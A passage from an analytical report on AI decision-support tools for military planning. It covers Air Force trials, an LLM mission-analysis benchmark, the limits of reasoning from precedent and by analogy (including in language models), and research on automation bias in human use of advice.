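In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three kinds of tool in a trial called MASH. One tool proposed actions, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last built COAs around those matches. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

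Linking tools can compound their errors. If each of the three tools were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected errors in between, the chain would be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The battle managers evaluated the tools and passed their criticisms to developers sitting behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software, but it means the battle managers were not independent judges of tools they had helped to shape. Henley gives no viability figures, and in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way.

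In a later DASH trial, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and the rules of engagement changed during play. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools, but gives none of the measurements.

### Expert grading of language models

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes its grading in much more detail, though it did not test COAs. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge. They gave twenty language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve planning documents, and asked for a mission analysis. Another language model graded the responses against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts.

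The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models, the pass rate was 58% for facts stated in one document, 49% for conclusions that combined several, and 33% for judgments that no document stated. In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians while separate orders call for planning regime change but not yet carrying it out. A good analysis must include the warning that mixing the two would make the protection look like a pretext for invasion. About 60% of the failures were omissions, which are hard to spot because every sentence in the plan may be correct.

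It is unclear whether 62% is a bad score, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues included no analyses written by officers. A human staff with the same documents might miss just as much. To check the grading, four qualified planners judged a sample of the same items, and their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If experts differ that much over narrow pass-or-fail questions, a verdict as broad as "viable and tactically valid" could depend heavily on who gives it.

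### Plans against an enemy who reacts

The tests of plans against staffs cover the four measures very unevenly:

| Test | Speed | Number of options | Viability | Success against a reacting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADET, blind grading | 16 person-hours for staffs, 0.4 with CADET | Not measured | Grades of 4.4 for staffs, 4.2 for CADET | Not measured |
| CADET, two teams | Aided team much faster | Not reported | Judged comparable | Not measured |
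| DASH-1 | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par | Not reported |
| DASH-2 | 16 minutes for staff, 8 seconds for software | 3 and 10 | Said to be on par; one tool at about 70% | Not reported |
| DASH-3 | 19 minutes for people, under one for software | Not reported | 48% for people, 97% for the best tool | Not reported |
| MASH | Five or six taskings in the time of one | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

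The last column matters because a fast planner may lose its advantage once the enemy learns its habits. CADET planned responses to the enemy reactions it estimated, but a real enemy might react differently. The StarCraft battles that tested COA-GPT had actual winners and losers, though the enemy mostly held fixed positions. Ohlund said that the latest DASH trial "focused on game theory", the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and that future trials will too. A direct test would have the same commander carry out a human staff's plan and a machine's plan many times each against the same free-playing opponent, and count the results.

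Crisis simulations do include opponents who react, but these opponents are governments. Park and colleagues mention recent simulations in which language models play rival national leaders. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a single model plays every country in each simulation, and the model used is GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or LLaMA 3.1. This shows how the models differ, but each faces only copies of itself, and an enemy general may think quite differently. To find out whether models recommend more escalation than people do, researchers must put both through the same crisis. A 2024 paper by Lamparth and colleagues, listed in *Thumb on the scale* (2026), compared models with human experts in wargames, but those models are now well out of date. Even a clear difference would need interpreting, since the more cautious player is not always right. The captain of the *Stark* held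 his fire in 1987 and Iraqi missiles hit his ship, while the captain of the *Vincennes* fired in 1988 and shot down an airliner.

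## Situations without a good precedent

A plan that does well in a trial can still fail in a war unlike the trial, and a plan taken from a past case can fail for the same reason. A situation is novel if it differs from every stored case in something that affects which action would work, and it may look ordinary. Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, gives the example of a parent about to drive the children to school at 8:30. A stored case matches this morning almost exactly, except that it took place at 8:50. The parent was late in that case and drove fast, which would be wrong to copy today.

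### Five faults

Two wars can look alike even when different factors shape their outcomes. In 2007 the United States sent more troops to Iraq to protect the population, and violence fell. By 2009 American commanders wanted to use much the same method in Afghanistan, which also had an insurgency and a weak government. In Iraq, however, many Sunni tribes had already turned against al-Qaeda and begun cooperating with the Americans. Without a similar change in Afghanistan, the same tactics might have a different result. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, suggests that listing the similarities and differences between the two countries might have made this clearer at the time.

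Sometimes a case record omits the decisive variable. Suppose a case describes a tank attack across a marsh in January. It gives the forces, the distances and the enemy's position, but doesn't mention that the marsh was frozen. A staff that finds this case in April may send its tanks into a marsh that has thawed. Changing the weights on the recorded features cannot prevent this mistake, because the state of the ground is not one of them.

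The enemy may also have studied the battle on which a recommendation is based. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft and tanks defeated Egypt within days, and a case base written the following year would have strongly favoured fast tank attacks with air support. When the Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal in October 1973, they had anti-aircraft missiles to keep Israeli aircraft away and infantry with anti-tank missiles. The first Israeli tank counterattacks failed with heavy losses. A famous success may be a worse guide than an obscure one because the enemy is more likely to have prepared for it.

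A record also shows the result of the action taken, but not what the alternatives would have led to. In October 1962 President Kennedy considered an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba but chose a naval blockade. The Soviet Union removed the missiles, so the blockade is recorded as a success, but nobody knows whether an air strike would have led to war.

More cases do not solve this problem if commanders had reasons for their choices. Suppose they usually send escorts with convoys on dangerous roads, and the records cover 200 convoys, with these invented figures:

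| Road | Escorted convoys lost | Unescorted convoys lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Safe | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 17 of 100 (17%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Escorts halve the losses on both types of road. But a program with no record of how dangerous each road was would find that escorted convoys did slightly worse, and might recommend sending convoys without escorts.

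Recorded battles are few and unrepresentative. The United States has not made a large landing on a strongly defended coast since the Korean War, so a staff planning one today would rely mostly on cases from before satellites and cruise missiles. The records of a badly defeated army may also be lost, and battles that generals wisely avoided are not recorded.

Dignum notes that even a simple situation has many parameters that could change the right action. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. In crisis management, a large enough case base is hard to assemble, and a system cannot build one by trial and error because its errors would do too much harm. The library in *Analogical Learning in Tactical Decision Games* held only 16 cases, all of them teaching exercises. They reflect what instructors think is worth teaching, which may differ from what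 is common in war.

### A river crossing with drones overhead

These faults are hardest to notice when the match looks good. Suppose a brigade has to cross a defended river tonight, and its case base dates from before small drones were common. The program finds an old crossing in which engineers built a floating bridge at night behind a smoke screen, and the whole brigade got across in six hours. The similarities, again invented, are:

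| Feature | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Width of the river | 0.9 |
| Speed of the current | 1.0 |
| Firmness of the banks | 0.8 |
| Force ratio | 0.9 |
| Enemy artillery | 0.9 |
| Bridging equipment | 0.9 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.9 |

Today's enemy has small drones with thermal cameras, which can spot warm vehicles in the dark and through ordinary smoke. A drone operator finds the bridge within minutes and directs artillery onto it. The old plan worked because the bridge stayed hidden for six hours, and this bridge will not. Every number in the table may be correct, and the enemy may even have the same guns as in the old case, but those guns are far more dangerous when someone can see where the shells land.

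An officer who notices the problem could add a feature for enemy drones. If the old crossing scores 0 on it, the total similarity of 5.4 is divided by seven instead of six, and the score falls to 0.77. Giving drones three times the weight of each other feature lowers it to 0.6. But none of the old cases involved drones, so all their scores fall in the same proportion and the old crossing stays at the top of the list. The new feature shows that the whole case base is a poor guide to tonight's crossing, but it does not provide a better plan.

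### What a novelty alarm can detect

A designer might add an alarm that warns the officer when no stored case is close enough to the current situation. A simple alarm would go off when the distance to the nearest case, defined as one minus the similarity score, exceeds a threshold such as 0.3. For the river crossing, the distance is 0.1, so the alarm does not go off. The alarm uses the same features as the search, so it cannot detect a difference that none of them records.

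The alarm can detect unusual values of the recorded features, such as a much wider river together with much stronger artillery, and familiar values in a combination far from any stored case. But because the score is an average, a complete mismatch on one of six equally weighted features adds only about 0.17 to the distance. If the other five match perfectly, the alarm will not go off, even if the mismatch is that the brigade has no bridging equipment.

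Other warnings can catch some of what distance misses. If an intelligence report mentions drones and the program has no field for them, it can alert the officer that this information was left out. If several close cases ended very differently, it can flag that the features do not explain the results. It can also compare events with what should happen under the plan, as Klein's fire commander did when he saw smoke under the eaves. If the plan depends on the bridge staying hidden and shells start landing around it after ten minutes, the program can warn that something is wrong, even if nobody yet knows what. This warning comes late, but it may still come before the whole brigade is on the bridge.

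When to decline to recommend a plan depends partly on what a bad plan would cost. Suppose a suitable plan gains g compared with what the staff would have done anyway, and an unsuitable one costs c. If p is the chance that the plan is suitable, recommending it pays on average only when

p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + g)

If a failed crossing does nine times as much harm as a successful one does good, the plan is worth following only if its probability of success is above 0.9. A similarity score of 0.9 measures only how alike two descriptions are, so it can't be used as that probability. Estimating the probability would require knowing how often plans with similar scores had worked, and there are rarely enough comparable battles for that.

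A more practical rule is for the program to decline to recommend a plan when a condition that the old plan depended on is false or unknown. Here the condition is that the enemy cannot see the bridge. HICAP applies a similar rule to its standard procedures. A program that declines can still show the staff the old crossing and the unanswered question. But something is always unknown in war, so a program that declines whenever anything is unknown will almost never recommend a plan.

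### Vietnam in 1965

People who reason from precedents without software make similar errors. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that American leaders used historical analogies to decide whether to bomb North Vietnam and send combat troops to the South, as well as to justify those decisions. In his account, analogies help leaders define a situation, see what is at stake and find a possible response. They also help leaders judge whether an option will succeed, whether it is morally right and how dangerous it is.

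Three comparisons were especially important. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, which suggested that giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war. In Korea in 1950, American troops helped stop a communist invasion of the South, but China entered the war when the Americans advanced towards its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, defeated a French garrison, and France soon gave up the war.

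Khong considers Korea the most influential of the three. The comparison made the conflict look like an invasion from the north that American troops could stop, and it made provoking China look dangerous. This helps explain why President Johnson sent troops but limited the bombing. Like Korea, Vietnam was a divided Asian country with a communist north, but the communists in South Vietnam relied heavily on guerrillas who lived among the population, and an army trained to hold a front line was poorly prepared to fight them.

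The political scientist Gavan Duffy questioned how much the analogies mattered, arguing that Khong's account neglected structure, the wider conditions that limit what leaders can do. Khong (2002) replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain. Cold War rivalry could make American intervention likely without explaining why Johnson chose this form of it.

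McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, answered the comparison with France in detail in a memorandum of 30 June 1965, reproduced in Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). He compared the political and military situations and concluded that the likeness was superficial, because France had been a colonial power, divided at home and worn down by seven years of war, while the United States had public support at home and was helping a government that had asked for help. Bundy cited a poll in which 62% of Americans approved of how the president was handling Vietnam.

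These differences were real, but his comparison depended on which forces he counted. He gave the French side 470,000 men against 350,000 Viet Minh, an advantage of about 1.3 to 1. He gave the Americans and South Vietnamese 320,000 against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, the communist forces in the South, an advantage of about 1.6 to 1. He mentioned a North Vietnamese regular army of more than 300,000 men but described it as being in the background. Adding 300,000 to the communist side would leave the Americans and South Vietnamese outnumbered by about 1.5 to 1.

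Bundy also compared France at the end of a long war with the United States near the start of its own. If a long war without victory turns the public against it, early support is weak evidence that support will last. Bundy reported that the Viet Minh had followed French politics closely and often exploited its divisions, but he did not ask whether they would try this on the Americans. American support later declined, and the troops left in 1973. This shows that he dismissed the French analogy too easily, though it does not prove that the analogy was right in every respect.

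The Vietnam War then became a precedent itself. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record examined the dangers of relying on historical analogies in American foreign policy, focusing on Munich and Vietnam as perhaps the two most influential. Munich is usually a warning against doing too little and Vietnam against doing too much, so a leader can find a precedent for either choice.

### Listing likenesses and differences

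The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May developed a method for this problem in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. As Donato describes it, decision-makers first write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody proposes an analogy, they list its likenesses and differences. If they found fewer than three of either, May advised them to discuss the analogy further. NASA includes the same lists in an outline on using history to make decisions.

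For the river crossing, the staff might write that they know the enemy has drones, are unclear about how many can fly at night, and presume that smoke will hide the bridge. Once written down, the presumption looks doubtful. Unlike a similarity score, the lists let an officer add a difference that the program has no field for, and that difference stays separate rather than being averaged into a single number.

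In the conclusion of his memorandum, Bundy lists many differences but names none of the "superficial similarities" he dismisses. May's rule would have required him to name three similarities, and one might have been the difficulty of defeating an enemy that could avoid battle until it was ready. But a person can also meet the rule by naming three trivial similarities.

Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers used analogies sparingly and examined the ones they used. Comparing a surprise air strike to the attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike, and the advisers dropped less useful parallels with Suez and Berlin. The crisis happened more than twenty years before the book appeared, so it is an example of good practice but not a test of the method. Donato himself says it would be simplistic to credit the outcome to the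 skilful use of history.

### How people find precedents

A list of likenesses and differences helps only with a precedent that someone has already thought of. The best evidence on how people think of precedents comes from the laboratory. In classic experiments from the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave participants a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he sends small groups along several roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. The participants then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

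About one in ten people solved the medical problem without reading the story about soldiers. Roughly a third solved it after reading the story, and about three-quarters did when the experimenters told them that the story might help. So many people could use the precedent but did not think of it, although they had read it shortly before. The story and the problem had little in common on the surface.

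In later experiments by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, people tended to remember stories with similar characters and objects, but when they saw the stories side by side, they gave more weight to shared relations in judging whether an inference was sound. The memory result fits the experiment with films such as *Jurassic Park*, in which surface resemblance more than doubled the rate at which people used a suitable analogy. An officer may therefore judge precedents fairly well but have trouble finding them.

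The program for tactical decision games filtered its cases by surface features, and its results show how much accuracy this loses. Hinrichs and colleagues used the filter to rank the five best precedents for each of 12 problems, then compared the rankings with those from a full match of relations. The average error was 12% of the library's size, or about two places among 16 cases. It rose to 16% when the full match allowed friendly forces to match only friendly forces, a rule the filter did not use.

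The program's proposed tasks were about 30% better with a relatively good precedent than with a poor one, but their quality declined only gradually down the ranking of precedents. Hinrichs and colleagues suggest that the program may be robust, since it did not depend on finding exactly the right case. The scoring may also have made the difference look smaller, because it gave partial credit for resemblance to an expert's solution, whether or not the task would have worked against an enemy. An attack could earn points where the expert had planned an ambush, and even an impossible task could earn some.

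### Analogies in language models

A language model's training text covers far more battles than any officer has read about, so the model could be very useful if it could identify which ones were relevant to the current situation. Researchers initially disagreed about whether such models could reason by analogy. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, matched or exceeded people on several types of analogy problem. In one type, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m".

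Critics suspected that the model relied on sequences it had seen in training. *Response* (2023) tested less familiar variants of these puzzles and questioned the original claim. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on invented alphabets, with some letters swapped or with symbols in place of letters. On simple problems, people still did well, but the models' scores dropped sharply. The models could usually name the next letter in the invented alphabet, so they seemed to understand it but failed to use it in the analogy. On harder problems, both people and models did poorly.

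The models also struggled with analogies between stories. The order of the possible answers affected their choices but not people's, and rewording the stories seemed to affect the models more than it affected people. This sensitivity to wording would matter to a staff, because two officers rarely describe a situation in the same words.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that models could solve the altered puzzles too. They let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, which helped it count positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. That is a fair answer if counting was the problem, but it also means the result depended on the model's tools. Lewis and Mitchell had deliberately used simple prompts and left step-by-step reasoning, and models trained for it, to later work.

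Studies from 2025 found that smaller models had weaknesses in reasoning by analogy and that models trained to reason did better. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B fell as the alphabet used in the problems moved further from its usual order. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models scored 83% to 91% on analogies and 73% to 78% on deduction.

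*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal representations of three language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, as they completed analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell". The study used only analogies for which the model knew both facts, so missing knowledge could not explain the errors. Sometimes a model failed because it had not represented the relation "author of", and sometimes it had represented the relation but did not apply it to the second book. Once people have identified a relation, they usually find it easier to apply. A small model on a headquarters computer could therefore explain correctly why an old plan worked and still recommend the wrong action for a new situation.

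Larger models did much better at recognizing parallel stories in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026). Each model received one story and rated how closely each of 20 others paralleled it. In one matching pair, a business owner says that hardship made them better, and a young presenter becomes stronger through repeated setbacks. Some of the wrong stories looked similar on the surface, so models could not rely on shared words alone.

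The measure was mean average precision, which reaches 1 if all the right stories rank above all the wrong ones. If there are two right stories and a model ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82, while two small Llama models scored about 0.35. Other models have since overtaken the two leaders, so 0.82 is probably not the current limit. But the test counted stories as parallel if they illustrated the same proverb. Two battles can both illustrate the value of patience even though different causes decided them, and a staff needs to know the causes.

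Other tests use unfamiliar tasks instead of analogies. In ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, a player has to work out interactive tasks by trial and error. Even a perfect score would not establish how a model would perform against a deceptive enemy. The player can test a guess and trust the response, and no opponent has studied the player beforehand. An enemy commander can leave a bridge lightly defended to invite an attack, let the first scouts cross safely, and open fire when the main force follows. An enemy who controls what a model observes may gain more if the model is good at learning from its observations. A commander also cannot repeat a failed crossing to find out what went wrong. To test how a model handles deception, researchers would need opponents who know its habits and have an incentive to mislead it.

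### Testing the remedies

The political scientist Alexander George called it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case. Using several cases helps when each has different peculiarities, but not when all of them have the same gap. For example, if nine out of ten old river crossings succeeded, the staff may feel more confident than with one success, but the ten cases contain no more information about drones than one does.

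Leaders can also choose several cases that teach the same lesson. The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, an article for military planners, describes how the North Korean invasion of 1950 reminded President Truman of Japan's seizure of Manchuria, Italy's attack on Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria. All three were acts of aggression in the 1930s that other powers had failed to stop. They differed from Korea in their local, domestic and international circumstances, and Truman's list included no case in which intervention had made things worse.

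Including failures in the case base would correct some of this. If every successful crossing used smoke, smoke looks essential, but if the failed crossings used it too, it may have made little difference. The case base for the tactical games paired each problem with an expert's solution, so it could not provide such comparisons. Failures also need a recorded cause, because a crossing that failed when the river flooded is little help in predicting one that might fail because of drones.

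Causal adaptation goes further, because it stores why the plan worked and checks whether that reason still holds. The sketch-map program did this when it looked for places where an attacker could both hide and reach its victim. In the river crossing, the result depends on how the reason is worded. If the record says "Smoke blocked the view from the far bank", that will still be true tonight, and the old plan would pass the check. The staff would consider every way of seeing the bridge, including from above, if the recorded reason were "The enemy could not see the bridge". This broader wording is more useful, but writing it takes a better understanding of the battle.

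Simulation is the best remedy for the missing alternatives. A staff can try smoke, a different site, several small crossings or no crossing at all, and run each many times, as in the HICAP test with trucks and helicopters. It can also test a plan that has no precedent. But the simulator may have the same gap as the case base. If the model has no drones, the bridge will survive every run, and the staff will then have both a precedent and a simulation in favour of a bad plan. To simulate an enemy who has learned from the past, the program needs an opponent that can change its tactics, which fixed enemy routes like those in the Swedish program do not allow.

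The easiest remedy is to ask what would make the analogy false. Neustadt and May recommend a version of this called Alexander's question, in which decision-makers ask what new evidence would change a present assumption. For the river crossing, the staff might ask what could destroy the bridge in its first hour. Artillery could if the enemy saw the bridge, and an officer who has followed recent wars will almost at once think of drones spotting it. The staff can then send someone to find out whether drones are flying over the river, or plan to drive them away before the engineers start work.

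The question works here because an officer already knows the missing fact. It cannot reveal a weapon that nobody on the staff has heard of, and someone who has made up their mind may not look hard for an answer. It is probably still the best place to start, since it takes minutes and needs no new data. The answer can also show which condition to record in the case base and what to add to the simulator.

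## Why people follow wrong advice and refuse right advice

A brigade may lose its bridge if nobody questions a flawed plan for a river crossing, but it may also lose a night by questioning a sound one. Psychologists have studied both mistakes for decades, mostly with students, pilots and doctors reading gauges or scans. Very few of these studies had people choose a course of action, so their percentages do not carry over to a headquarters, although the same causes may apply there.

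### Two errors, two denominators

Advice can be right or wrong, and a commander can follow it or refuse it. Suppose a commander receives 100 recommendations, with these invented results:

| | Followed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Wrong advice | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The commander followed six of the ten wrong recommendations, or 60%, and refused nine of the 90 right ones, or 10%. As shares of all 100 recommendations, these errors come to 6% and 9%, which makes refusal look like the commander's main fault. If the developers halved the number of wrong recommendations and the commander followed three of the remaining five, the share of wrong advice followed would fall to 3% of all 100, although the commander would be no more careful.

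In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the system's side on whether the percentage was above 25%. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The study gives the rate of automation bias as about 7%, which is 38 out of 560, but that total includes all the cases in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The choice of denominator makes a large difference. If the experts had started with the right answer and received wrong advice in 100 cases, for example, the rate among those cases would be 38%.

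The table can also cover errors of omission, if a missing alert counts as advice that nothing needs doing.

The table suits plans less well than tissue samples because several COAs may be workable, so a commander who refuses a good one can still succeed with another. A commander may also refuse a bad COA and choose something worse. Counting correct final decisions is therefore more useful than counting acceptances.

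### What the errors cost together

Let p be the share of recommendations that are right. Let a be the chance of a correct final decision when the advice is right, and r the chance of a correct final decision when it is wrong. Then

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose a system's recommendations are right 90% of the time (p = 0.9). A trusting team decides correctly in 98% of cases when the advice is right (a = 0.98) and in 40% when it is wrong (r = 0.4), so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.922. A sceptical team with a = 0.8 and r = 0.7 handles wrong advice much better, but its overall accuracy is only 0.79, below the 0.9 it would get by following every recommendation. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the sceptical team loses more by refusing good advice than it gains by catching bad advice.

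At p = 0.6, the trusting team falls to 0.748 and the sceptical team is slightly ahead at 0.76. The two are equal at p = 0.625. A team therefore cannot tell how sceptical to be unless it knows how accurate its system is.

People sometimes know when a machine is more reliable than they are. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that putting a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard in itself. But the Navy can judge the flight computer by a long record of launches, while a military staff has no comparable record for machine-made courses of action.

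### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments on automation bias. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

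According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six, it gave no prompt, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). On the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

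In the 1999 article, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. According to the abstract, the unaided students outperformed the others, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid was right on 88 events, so p = 0.88 in the formula. The aided students responded correctly to 83.03 of those, so a is about 0.94, and to 5.64 of the other 12, so r = 0.47. The total is 0.887. Without the aid, students got about 82% of the 88 events right and 99% of the 12.

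The aid added about 13 percentage points when it was right and subtracted about 52 when it was wrong. If students had reacted the same way to a less accurate aid, it would have stopped helping overall once its accuracy fell to about 80%. Later research on software that advises doctors follows the same pattern. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed that research in *Automation bias* and found that such software usually improved performance overall but also introduced new errors.

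The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith does not explain their mistakes. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when its prompts and its instructions were each 94% reliable.

### Imperfect advice in a simulated command task

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied the question in a more military setting in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. The software supported them in one of two ways. Information automation organised the data they needed, such as distances, and left the choice to them. Decision automation, which came in three forms, ranked or recommended the pairings. The software was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

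People decided faster with right advice than when working by hand. When the software was right 80% of the time, its errors lowered accuracy more under all three forms of decision automation than under information automation. When it was right only 60% of the time, its errors lowered accuracy under both kinds.

The difference at 80% probably arises because people given a list of distances still have to compare them and may notice one that looks odd, while a recommended pairing lets them skip that work. Most systems that propose COAs are more like the recommended pairing. HICAP, the evacuation planner, is partly an exception because its user has to answer questions about the enemy before choosing a case. The study had only 18 participants, too few to show precisely how reliability and type of support interact. Its task, choosing a pairing, is also closer to the weapon matching in the Air Force's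 second trial than to planning an operation.

### Why people check a dependable aid less

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed research from healthcare and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low.

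Checking a reliable system's recommendations rarely turns up an error. If the system is wrong once in 100 times, an officer who spends five minutes on each check works for more than eight hours, on average, to find one error. If it is wrong once in five times, the officer needs only 25 minutes. Frequent errors also remind people that the system can be wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, take the finding to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it. The varying aids were less accurate at times and also less predictable, and either difference could have kept people alert.

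Even with this finding, a more accurate system can lead to better decisions than a less accurate one. Suppose a system improves from p = 0.9 to p = 0.99, and the trusting team becomes more careless, so its r falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The team's accuracy still rises, from 0.922 to 0.972. It now makes the wrong decision on 80% of the wrong recommendations instead of 60%, but it receives only a tenth as many of them.

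The system's accuracy, p, can drop suddenly while the team's habits stay the same. A system might be right about 99% of ordinary river crossings but only 20% of crossings with drones overhead. The careless team would then be right about 36% of the time on the drone crossings, and it would fail to check the advice because the advice had been good for so long.

### Effort, workload and time

People also check less when checking is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. In experiments on prescribing, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when software gave them wrong advice than when they had no software. Those who spent less time on the references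 made more errors.

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, though researchers once thought of it mainly as a problem for people who monitor several things at once, like the students with the joystick. It typically appeared in single tasks when people had to diagnose a problem and the advice was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera linked the bias to cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased errors from automation bias. Lyell and Coiera also noted that few of the studies they reviewed tested statistically whether people made more errors with the aid than without it.

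Whether a commander follows wrong advice may depend more on how hard the advice is to check than on how busy the headquarters is. The students only had to glance at a gauge to see that the aid was wrong. To find the fault in a COA, a staff may have to work through routes, fuel, timing and the enemy's likely response, which means redoing much of the planning. A commander who uses software to save planning time has little reason to do that.

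Most lists of causes include time pressure, as does the one that Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, take from earlier reviews. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, the rate stayed at about 7% whether or not the experts had to hurry, though their mistaken estimates were further from the truth when time was short. The numbers were small and the comparison only descriptive, so this does not rule out an effect on the rate. It suggests measuring how bad the errors are as well as counting them, since a hurried staff might accept flawed plans no more often than before but keep worse flaws in them.

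### Authority and shared responsibility

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which an automated message falsely reported an engine fire. The airline pilots could easily have checked the message, and the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a real fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

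Skitka and colleagues suggest that people treat computers as authorities, partly because they think computers are smarter than they are. Aviation Today also suggests that a pilot who has not followed events closely doubts his own grasp of them and defers to the machine. The pilots may also have acted before they looked because they feared a fire. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, but it does show that a person can know the right rule and not apply it.

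People may also feel that checking is no longer their job. In the student experiment, those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). The students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have blamed the aid for their own poor performance. Students who recalled more wrong instructions from the aid also tended to follow fewer of them. Suspicion of the aid may have kept them from following it, or they may have recalled more errors because they had caught more.

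Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's test of 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. The co-pilot in each pair had multiplication problems to do while watching the instruments, so the result applies best to a second person who is also busy, as staff officers usually are. In a headquarters, the officer who passes on a recommendation may assume the commander will examine it, while the commander may assume the staff already has.

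Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Just telling students they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and no form of training reduced the number of events they missed. Training may help more with wrong instructions because they give a trained person something to question.

### Refusing right advice

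People who are confident in their own judgment rely less on advice, according to earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise. They reject more wrong advice, which raises r in the formula, but also more right advice, which lowers a. Confidence improves decisions only if people are more confident when they are right, and a commander's confidence from past wars may be misplaced in a new one. Romeo and Conti also describe a tendency to over-rely on systems that confirm one's beliefs and to neglect those that might correct them. A commander who favours a frontal attack may therefore check a plan for a flank attack closely but approve a frontal one after a quick look.

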